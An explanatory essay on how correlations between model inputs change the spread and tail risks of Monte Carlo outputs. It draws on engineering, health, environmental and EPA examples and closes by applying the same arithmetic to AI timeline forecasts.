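### Whether the bounds are too wide to use

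Dependency bounds allow for every joint distribution, including many implausible ones. The joint distribution that reaches an upper bound is built for one threshold. In the construction that Zhang and Richardson use, the inputs move together perfectly up to a percentile that depends on the threshold, and in exactly opposite directions above it. For the builder, the pairing that maximizes the chance of exceeding 115 never produces a total above 130. Generally, no single joint distribution reaches the bound at every threshold, so the edge of the parallelogram is not a distribution that the total could have.

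There is no obvious reason why labour and materials costs should rise together in nine projects out of ten and then move in opposite directions in the most expensive tenth. Knowing that the chance of exceeding 115 lies between 0% and 40% also does little to help a builder arrange a loan. Ferson and colleagues concede that varying the correlations is useful where the relationships between inputs are simple, and that the bounds are generally much wider than the results under independence. But they doubt that anyone can say in advance what "simple" means, since real data tend to have idiosyncrasies that simulated points lack. For instance, a safety valve that opens when two pressures are both high removes the joint extremes that a normal copula would include.

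A wide range matters less if the decision is the same across all of it. Ferson and colleagues give a standard engineering example, a pressurised tank that can rupture if certain combinations of six components fail. If the components fail independently, the chance of a rupture is about 3.5 in 100,000 each time the system operates. Without any assumption about dependence, it is between 3 and 14 in 100,000. An operator who can tolerate 1 in 1,000 therefore doesn't need to defend the assumption of independence. But if the limit is 5 in 100,000, the safety case depends on how the failures are related.

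Knowing more than a coefficient for particular pairs of inputs can also narrow the bounds sharply. In one version of the tank example, Ferson and colleagues suppose the analyst knows that some components fail independently and two others always fail together, and has both a correlation and a copula for another pair of events. They assume nothing about the dependence on one relay. The chance of a rupture then lies between 3.499 and 3.504 in 100,000. If they instead assume nothing about how the pressure switch is related to the components that back it up, the upper bound rises to 13.5 in 100,000, so that relationship is the one worth investigating.

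For most models, the implausibility of the bounds is a good reason not to treat their edges as likely outcomes. It does not justify relying on the normal copula alone, because an occasional event that drives both inputs to extremes is enough to produce tail dependence of the kind found in Florida's insurance claims. A modeller who expects such events can also run the model with a t copula, or add the event as a separate input that affects both of the others.

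## How large the error from assuming independence has been

Dependency bounds give the largest error that assuming independence could cause. Researchers have measured the error in practice by running the same models with and without the dependence between inputs. The errors ranged from negligible to sevenfold in the standard deviation, and assuming independence made the output distribution too narrow in some cases and too wide in others.

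### The dispute in health risk assessment

Faster personal computers and commercial software made Monte Carlo simulation popular in environmental health assessments around 1990. Dependencies between the inputs were hard to specify, so Smith and colleagues looked for rules of thumb for linearly correlated normal and lognormal inputs. According to Ferson and colleagues, they found that an analyst can ignore small correlations when estimating the mean of a linear function of the inputs.

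Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, extended this work to other distributions. They added, multiplied and divided two inputs, using every pairing of normal, lognormal, uniform and triangular distributions. The effects of correlation were similar to those already known for lognormal inputs, and relatively small overall. Changing the shape of an input's distribution could have a large effect. They also point out that correlation has little effect on the main part of the output distribution unless both the correlation and the variances are large.

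The assumed shape of the inputs' distributions can affect the output's spread as much as correlation does. Suppose an analyst knows only the lowest and highest possible values of two inputs and has to choose between a uniform distribution and a symmetric triangular one. Over the same range, the uniform distribution has a standard deviation √2 times as large. Choosing it for both inputs therefore increases the standard deviation of their sum by 41%, as much as raising the correlation from 0 to 1 would.

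The finding of Bukowski and colleagues holds for two inputs but not for many, so it is a poor guide to a long cost estimate. With a hundred inputs, switching from triangular to uniform distributions still increases the sum's standard deviation by 41%, but a correlation of 0.2 between every pair makes it 4.6 times as large.

Ferson and colleagues call the 1992 paper important but complain that other analysts have applied it far outside its conditions. Many risk models are nonlinear, and real dependence is often more complicated than a correlation coefficient can express. Most importantly, risk analysts usually care about the tails of the output, not its mean. Ferson and colleagues accept that assuming independence can get the centre of the output distribution about right, but warn that it can get the spread, and especially the tail probabilities, badly wrong.

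Both sides can be right about the same model. One example is the product of two lognormal factors, each with a median of 1 and σ = 0.3, so the 95th percentile of each is 1.64 times its median. The table compares the results under independence with those under a modest correlation of 0.3 between the factors' logarithms.

| Feature of the product | Independent | Log correlation 0.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
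| Median | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| Mean | 1.09 | 1.12 | +3% |
| 95th percentile | 2.01 | 2.22 | +10% |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.71 | 4.46 | +20% |
| Chance of exceeding 3.71 | 0.10% | 0.34% | 3.4 times |

An analyst can ignore this correlation when estimating the average risk, but not when showing that no more than one person in a thousand exceeds a safe dose, because the true number of people who exceed it is more than three times what the model gives.

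### Fatigue cracks in 68 specimens

Metal fatigue is an unusually good test case because engineers can compare simulated lifetimes with measured ones. In the mid-1970s Dennis Virkler, a doctoral student at Purdue University, grew cracks in 68 nominally identical specimens of an aluminium alloy by loading them repeatedly. He recorded the number of load cycles each crack took to reach each of 164 lengths. Annis (2003), in *Probabilistic Life Prediction Isn't as Easy as It Looks*, used these data to check the usual way of simulating fatigue life.

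The model is the Paris law, which gives the growth of a crack per load cycle:

growth per cycle = 10^C × (ΔK)^n

ΔK, the stress intensity range, measures how severely each cycle loads the tip of the crack. On logarithmic scales the law is a straight line with intercept C and slope n. Annis fitted a separate line to each of 68 specimens. C averaged −6.50 (standard deviation 0.143) and n averaged 2.87 (standard deviation 0.165). For any pair of C and n, the lifetime is the sum of the cycles needed for each small increase in crack length. Annis kept the load and the initial and final crack lengths fixed, so only C and n varied.

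The lifetimes calculated from the 68 fitted lines had a standard deviation of 0.0277 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, close to the 0.0302 of the measured lifetimes. Annis used 0.0277 as the baseline because no simulation based on the Paris law could be expected to do better. He then ran 1,000 trials for each of several methods of drawing C and n.

| How the simulation drew C and n | Standard deviation of log lifetime | Relative to baseline |
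|---|---|---|
| Jointly, with their correlation | 0.0280 | 1.01 |
| Independently | 0.198 | 7.1 |
| C random, n fixed at its average | 0.141 | 5.1 |
| n random, C fixed at its average | 0.149 | 5.4 |
| n random, C calculated from n | 0.0143 | 0.5 |

With the baseline figure, 95% of lifetimes lie within about 13% of the median, but with independent draws they lie only within a factor of 2.4 of it. The centre of the distribution hardly moved on the log scale, but the error in the tail was large. The measured lifetimes imply a 0.1% chance that a specimen fails before about 207,000 cycles. The independent simulation gave about 33%, a result that Annis says would probably force a costly redesign.

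The usual corrections also failed. Holding one parameter constant still left the standard deviation more than five times too large. Calculating C from n with a fitted straight line made it too small, because this removed the little variation in C that n does not explain.

### Why fitted parameters compensate for each other

The intercept C and the slope n have a correlation of −0.982. (C is the logarithm of the growth rate at ΔK = 1, and n is on its raw scale.) In straight-line fits to data to the right of the vertical axis, a steep slope goes with a low intercept. Independent draws often combine a steep slope with a high intercept, or a shallow slope with a low one. These lines miss the data entirely, and they make up about half of the trials.

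The log-space formula shows how much of the variance should cancel. The logarithm of the lifetime is approximately a constant minus C minus n × log₁₀(ΔK), where ΔK now stands for a typical value during the test. Annis's run with C fixed implies that log₁₀(ΔK) is about 0.149/0.165 = 0.90, or a ΔK of about 8 in the units of the test. The variance of the log lifetime is then:

0.143² + (0.90 × 0.165)² − 2 × 0.982 × 0.143 × (0.90 × 0.165) ≈ 0.0008

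The first two terms add up to 0.042, and the covariance term removes 98% of that. The square root of the remainder is 0.028, which agrees with the joint simulation. Without the covariance term, the formula gives 0.206, compared with 0.198 in the independent simulation.

When two large terms nearly cancel, the correlation estimate has to be accurate. Rounding it to −0.9 gives a standard deviation of 0.065, still 2.4 times the baseline. An engineer who knew only that the correlation was "strongly negative" would therefore avoid most, but not all, of the error from assuming independence.

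Annis mentions in a footnote that some of these covariances disappear if the analyst centres the data before fitting. The published standard deviations imply that if the engineer describes each line by its slope and its height at ΔK = 7, instead of its height at ΔK = 1, the two parameters are almost uncorrelated and the standard deviation of the height falls from 0.143 to 0.027. The lines fan out from near ΔK = 7, so most of the scatter in C came from extending them far to the left. Drawing the new parameters independently gives a standard deviation of about 0.028 for the log lifetime. How the modeller writes the equation therefore determines whether assuming independence causes a large error or almost none.

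Similar compensation occurs in nuclear physics, where researchers often approximate a theory by a series, fit its first coefficients to data and drop the rest. A prediction then contains errors from both the fitted coefficients and the missing terms. Carter, Furnstahl and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting correlations leads to misestimated model errors in EFT predictions*, studied the two errors in a toy problem with a known exact answer. They fitted a cubic polynomial to ten noisy points and treated the fourth-order term as the missing part.

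The coefficients and the missing term must together match the data, so an error in one tends to offset an error in the other. In the toy problem, the total uncertainty of a prediction was smaller than the uncertainty from either source alone. Carter and colleagues report that the few nuclear predictions that include both sources combine them as if they were independent. Doing that in the toy problem would overstate the standard deviation by more than 41%, because the combined value would be at least √2 times the smaller of the two standard deviations, and the actual total was below both.

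### A cancer screening model

Medical researchers also fit parameters they can't observe directly. Alarid-Escudero, Knudsen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Valuation of the Uncertainty of Calibrated Parameters*, modelled colorectal cancer in 50-year-old women and compared a colonoscopy every ten years with no screening. They fitted nine parameters to simulated data on cancers and on adenomas, the growths from which these cancers can develop. Two of the parameters, which set how the rate of new adenomas rises with age, had a correlation of −0.958 on raw values.

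The study measured the effect of uncertainty using the expected value of perfect information, which is the most a health system should pay, per patient, to remove all uncertainty about the parameters before choosing whether to screen. The figures below are for a health system willing to pay up to $66,000 for an extra year of life in full health.

| Treatment of the nine fitted parameters | Value of perfect information per patient |
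|---|---|
| Drawn jointly | $653 |
| Fixed at their most probable values | $685 |
| Drawn independently | $809 |

Assuming independence gave the widest spread of costs and health benefits, and overstated the value of further research by 24%. Fixing the fitted parameters, which ignores their uncertainty, came closer to the right answer than varying them independently. But if the health system would pay more than $81,000 for a healthy year, drawing the parameters jointly gave the highest value for further research.

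The 24% error is small compared with the error in the adenoma rate itself. The rate at age a is lγa^(γ−1), where l and γ are the two correlated parameters. If the correlation of −0.958 also holds approximately between ln l and γ, the published standard deviations imply that the log of the rate at age 60 has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Drawing l and γ independently gives 0.69, nearly five times as much. Most of that error did not affect the decision, because other uncertain inputs, such as costs and the accuracy of colonoscopy, mattered far more. When the researchers fixed those inputs and drew only the nine fitted parameters, jointly, perfect information was worth just 10 cents per patient.

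Naveršnik and Rojnik, in *Handling Input Correlations in Pharmacoeconomic Models*, found a similar pattern in published studies of the costs and benefits of medicines. Adding correlations usually left the best option unchanged but significantly changed the value of further information. That makes sense if the best option is the one with the highest average net benefit, since correlation often has little effect on averages. The value of further information depends on how often, and by how much, the apparent best option is wrong, so the spread matters. The results depended mainly on the strength of the linear correlation and were similar for different forms of dependence, so a correlation coefficient may be enough for decisions of this kind, even though it leaves the tails largely undetermined.

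### Life cycle assessment

A life cycle assessment adds up the environmental impacts of making and using a product, and can have a great many inputs. In *Parametrization to solve the issue of correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis*, Heijungs, Mondello and Guinée observe that several papers on uncertainty in these assessments mention only briefly that they ignore correlation. They acknowledge that including correlation is hard in large studies, but think it would make the results more realistic and might change the conclusions.

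Groen and Heijungs (2017), in *Ignoring correlation in uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in life cycle assessment*, calculated the output variance of an artificial model of electricity production both by sampling and with a variance formula, and the two methods agreed closely. The formula also predicts whether a correlation will raise or lower the output variance, and by how much. It needs only a measure of spread for each input, not a full distribution, so an analyst can use it to decide which correlations are worth estimating before collecting data on them.

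Correlation lowered the variance in a model of greenhouse gas emissions from milk production, which Groen describes in *Discussion*, part of a 2016 doctoral thesis. The model included the positive correlation between how much cows eat and how much milk they give. Because feed raises the emissions per kilogram of milk and milk yield lowers them, this correlation made the result less uncertain. Average emissions were between 1.08 and 1.12 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilogram of milk, depending on how much the cows grazed. Groen found that the correlation coefficient was itself an important input.

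The thesis summary does not quantify the reduction, but an invented example illustrates its possible size. Suppose emissions per kilogram of milk are feed × methane per kilogram of feed ÷ milk yield. Feed and yield each have a log standard deviation of 0.1, with a correlation of 0.8 between their logs, and methane per kilogram of feed has a log standard deviation of 0.15. The log standard deviation of the result is 0.163, but assuming independent inputs would give 0.206, which is 27% too high.

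In *Uncertainty correlation and Monte Carlo sampling in LCA*, a talk on behalf of the ecoinvent life cycle database, Bourgault (2015) told analysts that ignoring correlation overestimates uncertainty. This is too strong as a general rule, since Groen and Heijungs show that a correlation can also increase the output variance. But it is often right for shares that add up to 100%, which the talk recommended describing with Dirichlet distributions. For example, a power grid might burn coal, which emits 1 kg of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, and gas, which emits 0.5 kg. If the coal share has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the gas share falls by as much as the coal share rises, average emissions have a standard deviation of 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour. Drawing the shares independently, with the same standard deviations, gives 0.11 kg, partly because the shares in some trials add up to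 more or less than 100%.

### Models in which independence gave too narrow a range

When costs or losses rise together, assuming independence understates the spread of their total. This is the opposite of the error in the cases so far, which mostly involve fitted parameters, fixed totals and quotients, and its size also varies widely. In GAO's airframe estimate, including correlation raised the budget at the 80th percentile by only about 1%. In Kousky and Cooke's insurance example, a correlation of just 0.01 between policies nearly tripled the price an insurer would have to charge.

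Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, considers an importer deciding how many animals in a herd to test for a disease. Testing costs money, a positive result means destroying the herd, and a missed infection can start an outbreak. The infection probability lies between 0.02% and 0.32%, and the cost of an outbreak between 5 million and 20 million. The analyst knows little else about either, so the model uses bounds on their distributions. The test's two error rates have exact distributions, but the rates are related because a stricter test misses more infections and raises fewer false alarms.

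Iskandar ran eleven scenarios with different assumptions about dependence and calculated the expected loss and the chance of a very large loss. Both changed materially with the assumptions, and the analyses that ignored or simplified dependence gave a narrower range of plausible outcomes. This was partly inevitable, because bounds that allow any dependence include the independent case and so can't be narrower than the bounds under independence. The result shows that an analyst who assumes independence without evidence overstates certainty, but it doesn't show that the true dependence would have made the loss more variable.

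### What predicts a large error

For two inputs, the size of the error depends on their correlation and on how similar they are in importance. An input's importance here is the size of its weight times its standard deviation, or, in log space, the size of its elasticity times its log standard deviation. Call the two importances u and v. Let k be the correlation, with its sign reversed if one input raises the output and the other lowers it. The true variance divided by the variance under independence is then:

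1 + 2kuv/(u² + v²)

The fraction is largest when u and v are equal. The table shows the resulting error for two nearly perfect correlations.

| Smaller importance ÷ larger | k = −0.98: independence overstates the standard deviation by a factor of | k = 0.98: independence understates it by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.34 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.09 |

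The fatigue model is close to the case in the first row, because C and n contributed almost equally to the variance of the log lifetime. If one had been ten times as important as the other, ignoring the same correlation would have caused an error of about 11%.

The table also shows why the largest errors in two-parameter models are overstatements. The effects of two inputs can cancel almost completely, so assuming independence can overstate the spread by any factor, but it can never understate it by more than a factor of √2. A severe understatement requires many inputs, as in a long cost estimate.

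Other sources of uncertainty can hide either kind of error. Annis calculates that if the fatigue model had another, independent source of variation with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the total standard deviation would be 0.54 with the mistake and 0.50 without it. According to *Covering Unknown Correlations in Bayesian Priors by Inflating Uncertainties* (2025), an assumed correlation between two background parameters can significantly change the reported uncertainty of a statistical estimate. The size of the change depends on the relative sizes of the variances, and the assumption stops mattering once the data constrain those parameters tightly.

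Large variances matter most in products and quotients, such as the shop's revenue. If 95% of the true outputs lie within a factor of 2 of the median, a log standard deviation seven times too large widens that range to a factor of 128.

The relative error also grows towards the tails. Suppose the output is normal and assuming independence makes its standard deviation too small by a factor of only 1.1. A value with a modelled 5% chance of being exceeded then has a true chance of 6.7%. The true chance is 2.5 times the modelled chance when the latter is one in a thousand, and nearly eight times when it is one in a million.

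## When assuming independence is cautious and when it is not

A modeller who suspects that inputs are correlated rarely knows how strongly. The direction of the correlation is often enough to tell whether assuming independence is safe, but this also depends on the decision, so the same assumption can be cautious for one user and not for another.

### Three questions

Whether assuming independence is cautious depends on whether correlation between the inputs widens or narrows the output distribution, which side of the median the bad outcome is on, and whether the decision is based on a tail probability, a percentile or a mean.

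Suppose a town council estimates the years left in its landfill as remaining space ÷ space used per year, and the median estimate is ten years. Both inputs are lognormal with σ = 0.5, and their logarithms are jointly normal.

Correlation widens the output if the covariance terms add up to a positive number and narrows it if the sum is negative. The landfill model has only one such term, and because its two inputs have weights of opposite sign, positive correlation between them narrows the output. The inputs would be positively correlated if the operator takes in other towns' waste whenever there is room to spare. They would be negatively correlated, which widens the output, if the waste packs down less than expected, because less space would remain and each year's waste would take up more of it.

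| Years until the landfill is full | Log correlation −0.5 | Independent | Log correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 4 or less | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| Chance of 15 or less | 68% | 72% | 79% |
| Chance of more than 25 | 15% | 10% | 3% |
| 5th percentile | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Median | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mean | 14.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |

Suppose the true log correlation is 0.5, so the independent model's output distribution is too wide. If the council needs four years to open a new site, the model puts the chance of running out of space first at 10% when it is really 3%, so assuming independence is cautious. If the council needs fifteen years, the model puts that chance at 72% when it is really 79%, so the assumption is not cautious. The direction of the error changes because widening a distribution moves probability away from the median on both sides. This adds probability to a range of bad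 outcomes that excludes the median, but if the range includes the median, some of its probability moves out past the limit.

The independent model also triples the chance that the landfill is still open after 25 years. A haulage firm might build a depot next door in the hope that it will be. The excess width makes the council cautious about an early closure, but it leads the firm to underestimate the risk of closure within 25 years, because that range includes the median.

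Whether assuming independence is cautious can depend on the statistic used, even for one user concerned about one risk. A council that assumes independence and plans around the 5th percentile will prepare for closure in 3.1 years instead of 4.4, which is cautious. If it plans around the mean, it will expect closure in 12.8 years instead of 11.3 and start preparing too late.

| What the decision rests on | Dependence widens the output, so independence is | Dependence narrows the output, so independence is |
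|---|---|---|
| Chance of a feared range that excludes the median | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Chance of a feared range that includes the median | Conservative | Anticonservative |
| High percentile, where high values are feared | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Low percentile, where low values are feared | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Median | About right | About right |
| Mean of a sum or difference | Exact | Exact |
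| Mean of a product or quotient, where high values are feared | Anticonservative | Conservative |
| Mean of a product or quotient, where low values are feared | Conservative | Anticonservative |

The table holds for sums of jointly normal inputs and for products and quotients of jointly lognormal inputs. For other distributions it is only a guide, because a wider output can have a lower 95th percentile when losses are rare and all-or-nothing.

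### Outputs that are a maximum or a minimum

Some outputs depend on the last or the first of several events. The builder's client, for instance, cannot move in until an electrician, a plumber and a fire inspector have all approved the house, so the moving date is the latest of the three approval dates. Suppose each approval has a 50% chance of arriving by week 10.

| Dependence between the dates | All three by week 10 | At least one by week 10 |
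|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Jointly normal, every correlation 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 50% | 50% |
| Any dependence | 0% to 50% | 50% to 100% |

If the three approvals are independent, the chance that all of them have arrived is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The chance that none has arrived is also 12.5%, so the chance that at least one has arrived is 87.5%. Under perfect positive dependence, the approvals arrive together or not at all, so the chance of all three and the chance of at least one are both 50%.

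Here dependence shifts the whole distribution. If each date is normal with a standard deviation of four weeks, the median of the latest date is week 13.3 under independence and week 10 under perfect positive dependence. The median of the earliest date moves the other way, from week 6.7 to week 10. For either date, whether independence is cautious therefore depends on whether the user fears an early date or a late one, not on which side of the median the feared outcome lies. If the approvals are positively dependent, assuming independence is cautious for a client who can move in only after the last approval and fears a delay. It understates the risk for a builder whose bank releases money at the first approval and who fears a late payment.

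Safety engineers face this problem in fault trees, which calculate the chance of an accident from the chances of simpler events. An explosion may need both fuel vapour and a spark, while a chain of components fails if any one does. Ferson and colleagues give bounds for both cases. The chance that several events all happen is at most the smallest of their individual chances. The chance that at least one happens is between the largest individual chance and the sum of them all, capped at 100%.

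If a system needs three components that fail with probabilities of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, independence gives a 0.599% chance of failure. The true figure must lie between 0.3% and 0.6%, so assuming independence can't be far wrong. If the three are backups for one another, independence gives a chance of six in a billion that all fail, but the true figure could be as high as one in a thousand. Ferson and colleagues warn that fire, flooding, vibration or a shared repair history can make backups fail together, and that in practice such common causes often outweigh random faults. Dependence can also be negative. If one of two backups always starts first, it takes most of the wear, so the other is likely to be in better condition when the first one fails.

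A project schedule often combines sums and maxima. Suppose three crews each do four tasks in a row, each crew needs 20 weeks on average, and the project ends when the last crew finishes. The task times are jointly normal, each with a standard deviation of two weeks. Raising the correlation between every pair of tasks from 0 to 0.3 lowers the chance of finishing after week 20 from 87.5% to 71%, because all three crews are more often on time together. But the chance of finishing after week 28 rises from 7% to 15%, because correlation within each crew's tasks widens the distribution of that crew's total. For a model like this, the modeller has to run the simulation with and without the correlation and compare the results at the date that matters.

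### Whether an output that is too wide is safe

An output that is too wide can understate risk, although people often treat excess width as harmless. Ferson and Long (1995), in *Conservative Uncertainty Propagation in Environmental Risk Assessments*, set two conditions for a conservative method. The estimated risk must not be systematically lower than the real one, and the uncertainty around it must not be narrower than the data justify. An output that is too wide meets the second condition but can fail the first, as the landfill model does for the council that needs fifteen years.

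When the model overstates the risk, the council may spend money on a new site too early. If its rule is to start on one once the chance of filling up within four years exceeds 5%, a modelled chance of 10% will trigger the work even when the true chance is 3%. In a white paper on probabilistic risk analysis, EPA (2014) makes the related point that a high estimate based on deliberately cautious assumptions may be biased, so the agency should compare the cost of acting with the cost of a more refined analysis.

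Excess width can also lead to the wrong choice between two options. Suppose a city buys whichever of two flood barriers has the lower 95th percentile of damage. The first has a median damage of $10 million and a true log standard deviation of 0.5, so its 95th percentile is $23 million. A model that leaves out a narrowing correlation gives a log standard deviation of 0.71 and a 95th percentile of $32 million. If engineers have correctly estimated the second barrier's 95th percentile at $27 million, the city will buy the second barrier, even though the first has the lower true 95th percentile.

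An output that is too wide can also do harm by delaying a decision. EPA describes one of its main challenges as judging how much uncertainty is too much for a decision, and weighing that against the harm of postponing it. Overstated uncertainty makes postponement look more reasonable than it is. It can also exaggerate the value of further research, as in the colorectal cancer model. A decision-maker may then wait for a study that had little chance of changing the decision.

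An output distribution that is too wide is safe for screening out risks. If the model overstates the chance of harm and that chance is still acceptable, correcting the width would only strengthen the conclusion, provided the rest of the model is right. If the chance is unacceptable, the modeller has learned little, because the excess width may be the reason. When the output is too narrow, the unacceptable result is the informative one. If assuming independence understates a risk and the estimate is still above the limit, the case for acting does not depend on estimating the correlation.

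### Four possible defaults

When the dependence between inputs is unknown, the modeller still has to choose how to represent it. The options give very different results for the product of two lognormal quantities that Ferson tested against a limit of 14.

| Default | Chance that the product exceeds 14 |
|---|---|
| Independence | 6.5% |
| Guessed log correlation of 0.3 | 8.8% |
| Perfect positive dependence | 13% |
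| No assumption | 0% to 25% |

Assuming independence requires no data and is already the software's default. Ferson and colleagues accept that the assumption is clearly justified in many situations, and that dependence is irrelevant when one of the two inputs is a fixed number. But they reject treating a lack of evidence about dependence as evidence of independence. They call some uses of the assumption laughable, such as assuming that a component's mass is independent of its surface area. They also warn against inferring that two inputs are independent because each is independent of a third. For example, labour costs and timber prices may rise together even though both are independent of rainfall.

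Perfect dependence is as easy to simulate as independence, and Ferson and colleagues consider it a better default in some cases, for example when one supplier made all the parts. To use it as a cautious default, the modeller has to set the inputs so that those that raise the output are high exactly when those that lower it are low. This gives the widest possible distribution for a sum or the logarithm of a product, but not the highest possible chance of exceeding a limit. In Ferson's example, the highest possible chance is nearly twice the chance under perfect dependence. Perfect dependence also badly exaggerates the spread in models with many inputs. If a hundred equally uncertain inputs are really independent, assuming perfect dependence makes the standard deviation of their sum ten times too large.

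A guessed correlation uses what the modeller knows about the subject, and it is likely to be closest to the truth when that knowledge is good. Cost analysts already work this way with their conventional values of 0.2 or 0.3. But the result also depends on how correlation is defined. Ferson and colleagues take two events with probabilities of 29% and 22% and a correlation of 0.2. The chance that both happen is 10.1% under one definition and 7.0% under another, which is close to the 6.4% that independence gives. At a correlation of −1, the first definition produces a negative probability, because events with these probabilities can't be that negatively correlated.

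Trying several guesses at the correlation is safer than relying on one. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), written for assessments of hazardous waste sites, gives the example of a chemical in fish. An angler's intake depends on the size of each meal and the number of meals a year, which may be correlated because keen anglers may eat larger fish meals and eat them more often. The advisory limit in the example is 7.0 micrograms a day.

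| Rank correlation | Median intake (micrograms a day) | Mean | 95th percentile | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 9.0 |

A regulator who wants 95% of anglers below the limit can ignore the correlation, because the 95th percentile stays under 7.0 in all three runs. The correlation matters if the target is 97.5%, because the 97.5th percentile is below the limit at a correlation of 0.1, equal to it at 0.5 and above it at 0.9. The example draws on a survey of 250 anglers on the Savannah River, which found a Kendall correlation of 0.17 between the two habits. If the habits depend on each other as jointly normal variables do, that corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.25, which would keep the 97.5th percentile below the limit, so a rough estimate of the correlation is enough for this decision.

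The remaining option is to assume nothing and calculate dependency bounds. Ferson and colleagues want analysts to start there and narrow the bounds as evidence comes in, instead of assuming independence until they find a reason not to. They think it is healthy when the bounds are too wide for a decision, because this pushes people to collect data. In their view, an analysis built on convenient assumptions too often repeats what its users already believed. The weakness of this position is that collecting data takes time. A council with four years of landfill space left may not be able to wait for a study of waste compaction.

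The choice can differ between pairs of inputs, as the pressurised tank example showed. For most models, it makes sense to first work out which way correlation would shift the result, then keep independence where it is conservative and the result is acceptable. Where independence is anticonservative, the modeller can quickly test the decision by running the model with the inputs perfectly aligned. If the decision does not change, estimating the correlation is seldom worth the effort. If it does, the modeller can try a range of correlations for the most influential pairs. Dependency bounds are worth computing when a few inputs drive the result and a wrong answer would have serious consequences, as with backup safety systems.

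### What official guidance asks for

EPA's May 1997 policy accepts Monte Carlo analysis in risk assessments if the data are adequate and the assumptions credible. The *Guiding Principles* of the same year require analysts to account for moderate to strong dependencies. Analysts are told to begin with numerical experiments that test how much known or suspected dependencies affect the result. They must then include any dependency with a significant effect in the analysis, and should concentrate on the inputs to which the output is most sensitive.

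EPA and Ferson and colleagues therefore agree that analysts should not ignore dependence. EPA's principles call for analysts to account for it when they have reason to suspect that two inputs are related, while Ferson and colleagues expect analysts to have a reason to believe the inputs are unrelated before assuming independence. When data are lacking, EPA asks for a range of assumed dependencies, which is a weaker test than dependency bounds, particularly if the analyst varies only a correlation coefficient.

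The Superfund guidance advises analysts to look first for physical reasons why two inputs might be related. Its example is the surf scoter, a diving duck. Independent draws can pair the largest body weight with the smallest food intake, which does not happen in real ducks. EPA warns that neglecting a correlation may make the tails of the risk estimate too short, but for this duck it is more likely to make them too long. A dose is usually the amount eaten divided by body weight, so a positive correlation between the two narrows the dose distribution. If each has a log standard deviation of 0.2 and the correlation between their logs is 0.8, the dose has a log standard deviation of 0.13, but independent draws give 0.28.

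According to the same guidance, it is better to build the relationship into the model, for example by calculating food intake from body weight, than to simulate a correlation. Ferson and colleagues agree that this can work but think it impossible as a general approach, because the underlying causes soon become too complicated. They note that a dam engineer could hardly break rainfall patterns down into independent variables when meteorologists can't.

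EPA's 2014 white paper is a reference document, not binding guidance. It keeps the preference for modelling a dependence directly and refers readers to Ferson and colleagues for methods. A peer reviewer of a draft objected that EPA had left out a significant disadvantage of probabilistic analysis, which is that it requires assumptions about the dependence among all the input distributions (EPA, 2013).

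The white paper also describes weak dependencies as typically of no practical importance. That is reasonable for an exposure model with two or three important inputs, unless the decision depends on a very small tail probability. Ignoring weak dependencies is unsafe for a sum of a hundred inputs, where even a correlation of 0.05 between every pair more than doubles the standard deviation.

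## Covariance terms in AI timeline models

An AI timeline model estimates how long AI systems will take to reach a chosen level of ability. In most of these models, the estimate is roughly the remaining distance multiplied or divided by a pace of progress. The spread of arrival dates therefore depends on the covariance between the logarithms of distance and pace, as it did for the shop's revenue and the court's backlog.

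### Doublings multiplied by doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a set success rate. Suppose the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, so that after t months it is H₀ × 2^(t/D). It reaches a required horizon H* when t = D × log₂(H*/H₀). The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed, N, so the arrival time is:

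T = N × D

Both exponents are 1, so the covariance term in the variance of ln T is +2ρσ₁σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the log standard deviations of N and D, and ρ is the correlation between their logarithms. Positive correlation widens the distribution of arrival times because trials with many doublings also tend to have slow ones.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI needs 10 more doublings, with an 80% range of 5 to 20, and that the doubling time is 5 months, with an 80% range of 3.1 to 8. The two inputs are jointly lognormal. An 80% range reaches 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median on the log scale, so the log standard deviation is σ₁ = ln 2/1.28 = 0.54 for the number of doublings and, by the same method, σ₂ = 0.37 for the doubling time.

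| Log correlation (ρ) | Covariance term | Log standard deviation of T | 80% range (years) | Chance of arrival within 2 years | Chance of arrival after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.24 | 0.44 | 2.4 to 7.3 | 5% | 2% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.8 to 9.6 | 13% | 9% |
| 0.6 | +0.24 | 0.82 | 1.5 to 11.9 | 18% | 14% |

The median is 50 months, or 4.2 years, in every row. Two years is 0.48 times the median, and the natural log of 0.48 is −0.73. On the log scale, two years is therefore 1.12 standard deviations below the median under independence, but only 0.90 below at a correlation of 0.6. The chance of arrival within two years is more than three times as high in the last row as in the first, although all three rows use the same two marginal distributions.

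In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used this form for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. They estimated when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. They started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability. Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years of work, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. At 2,000 working hours per year, reaching that horizon takes 16.3 doublings, with a range of 9.4 to 23.2. Their doubling time was about 4.5 months, with a range of 2.5 to 9.

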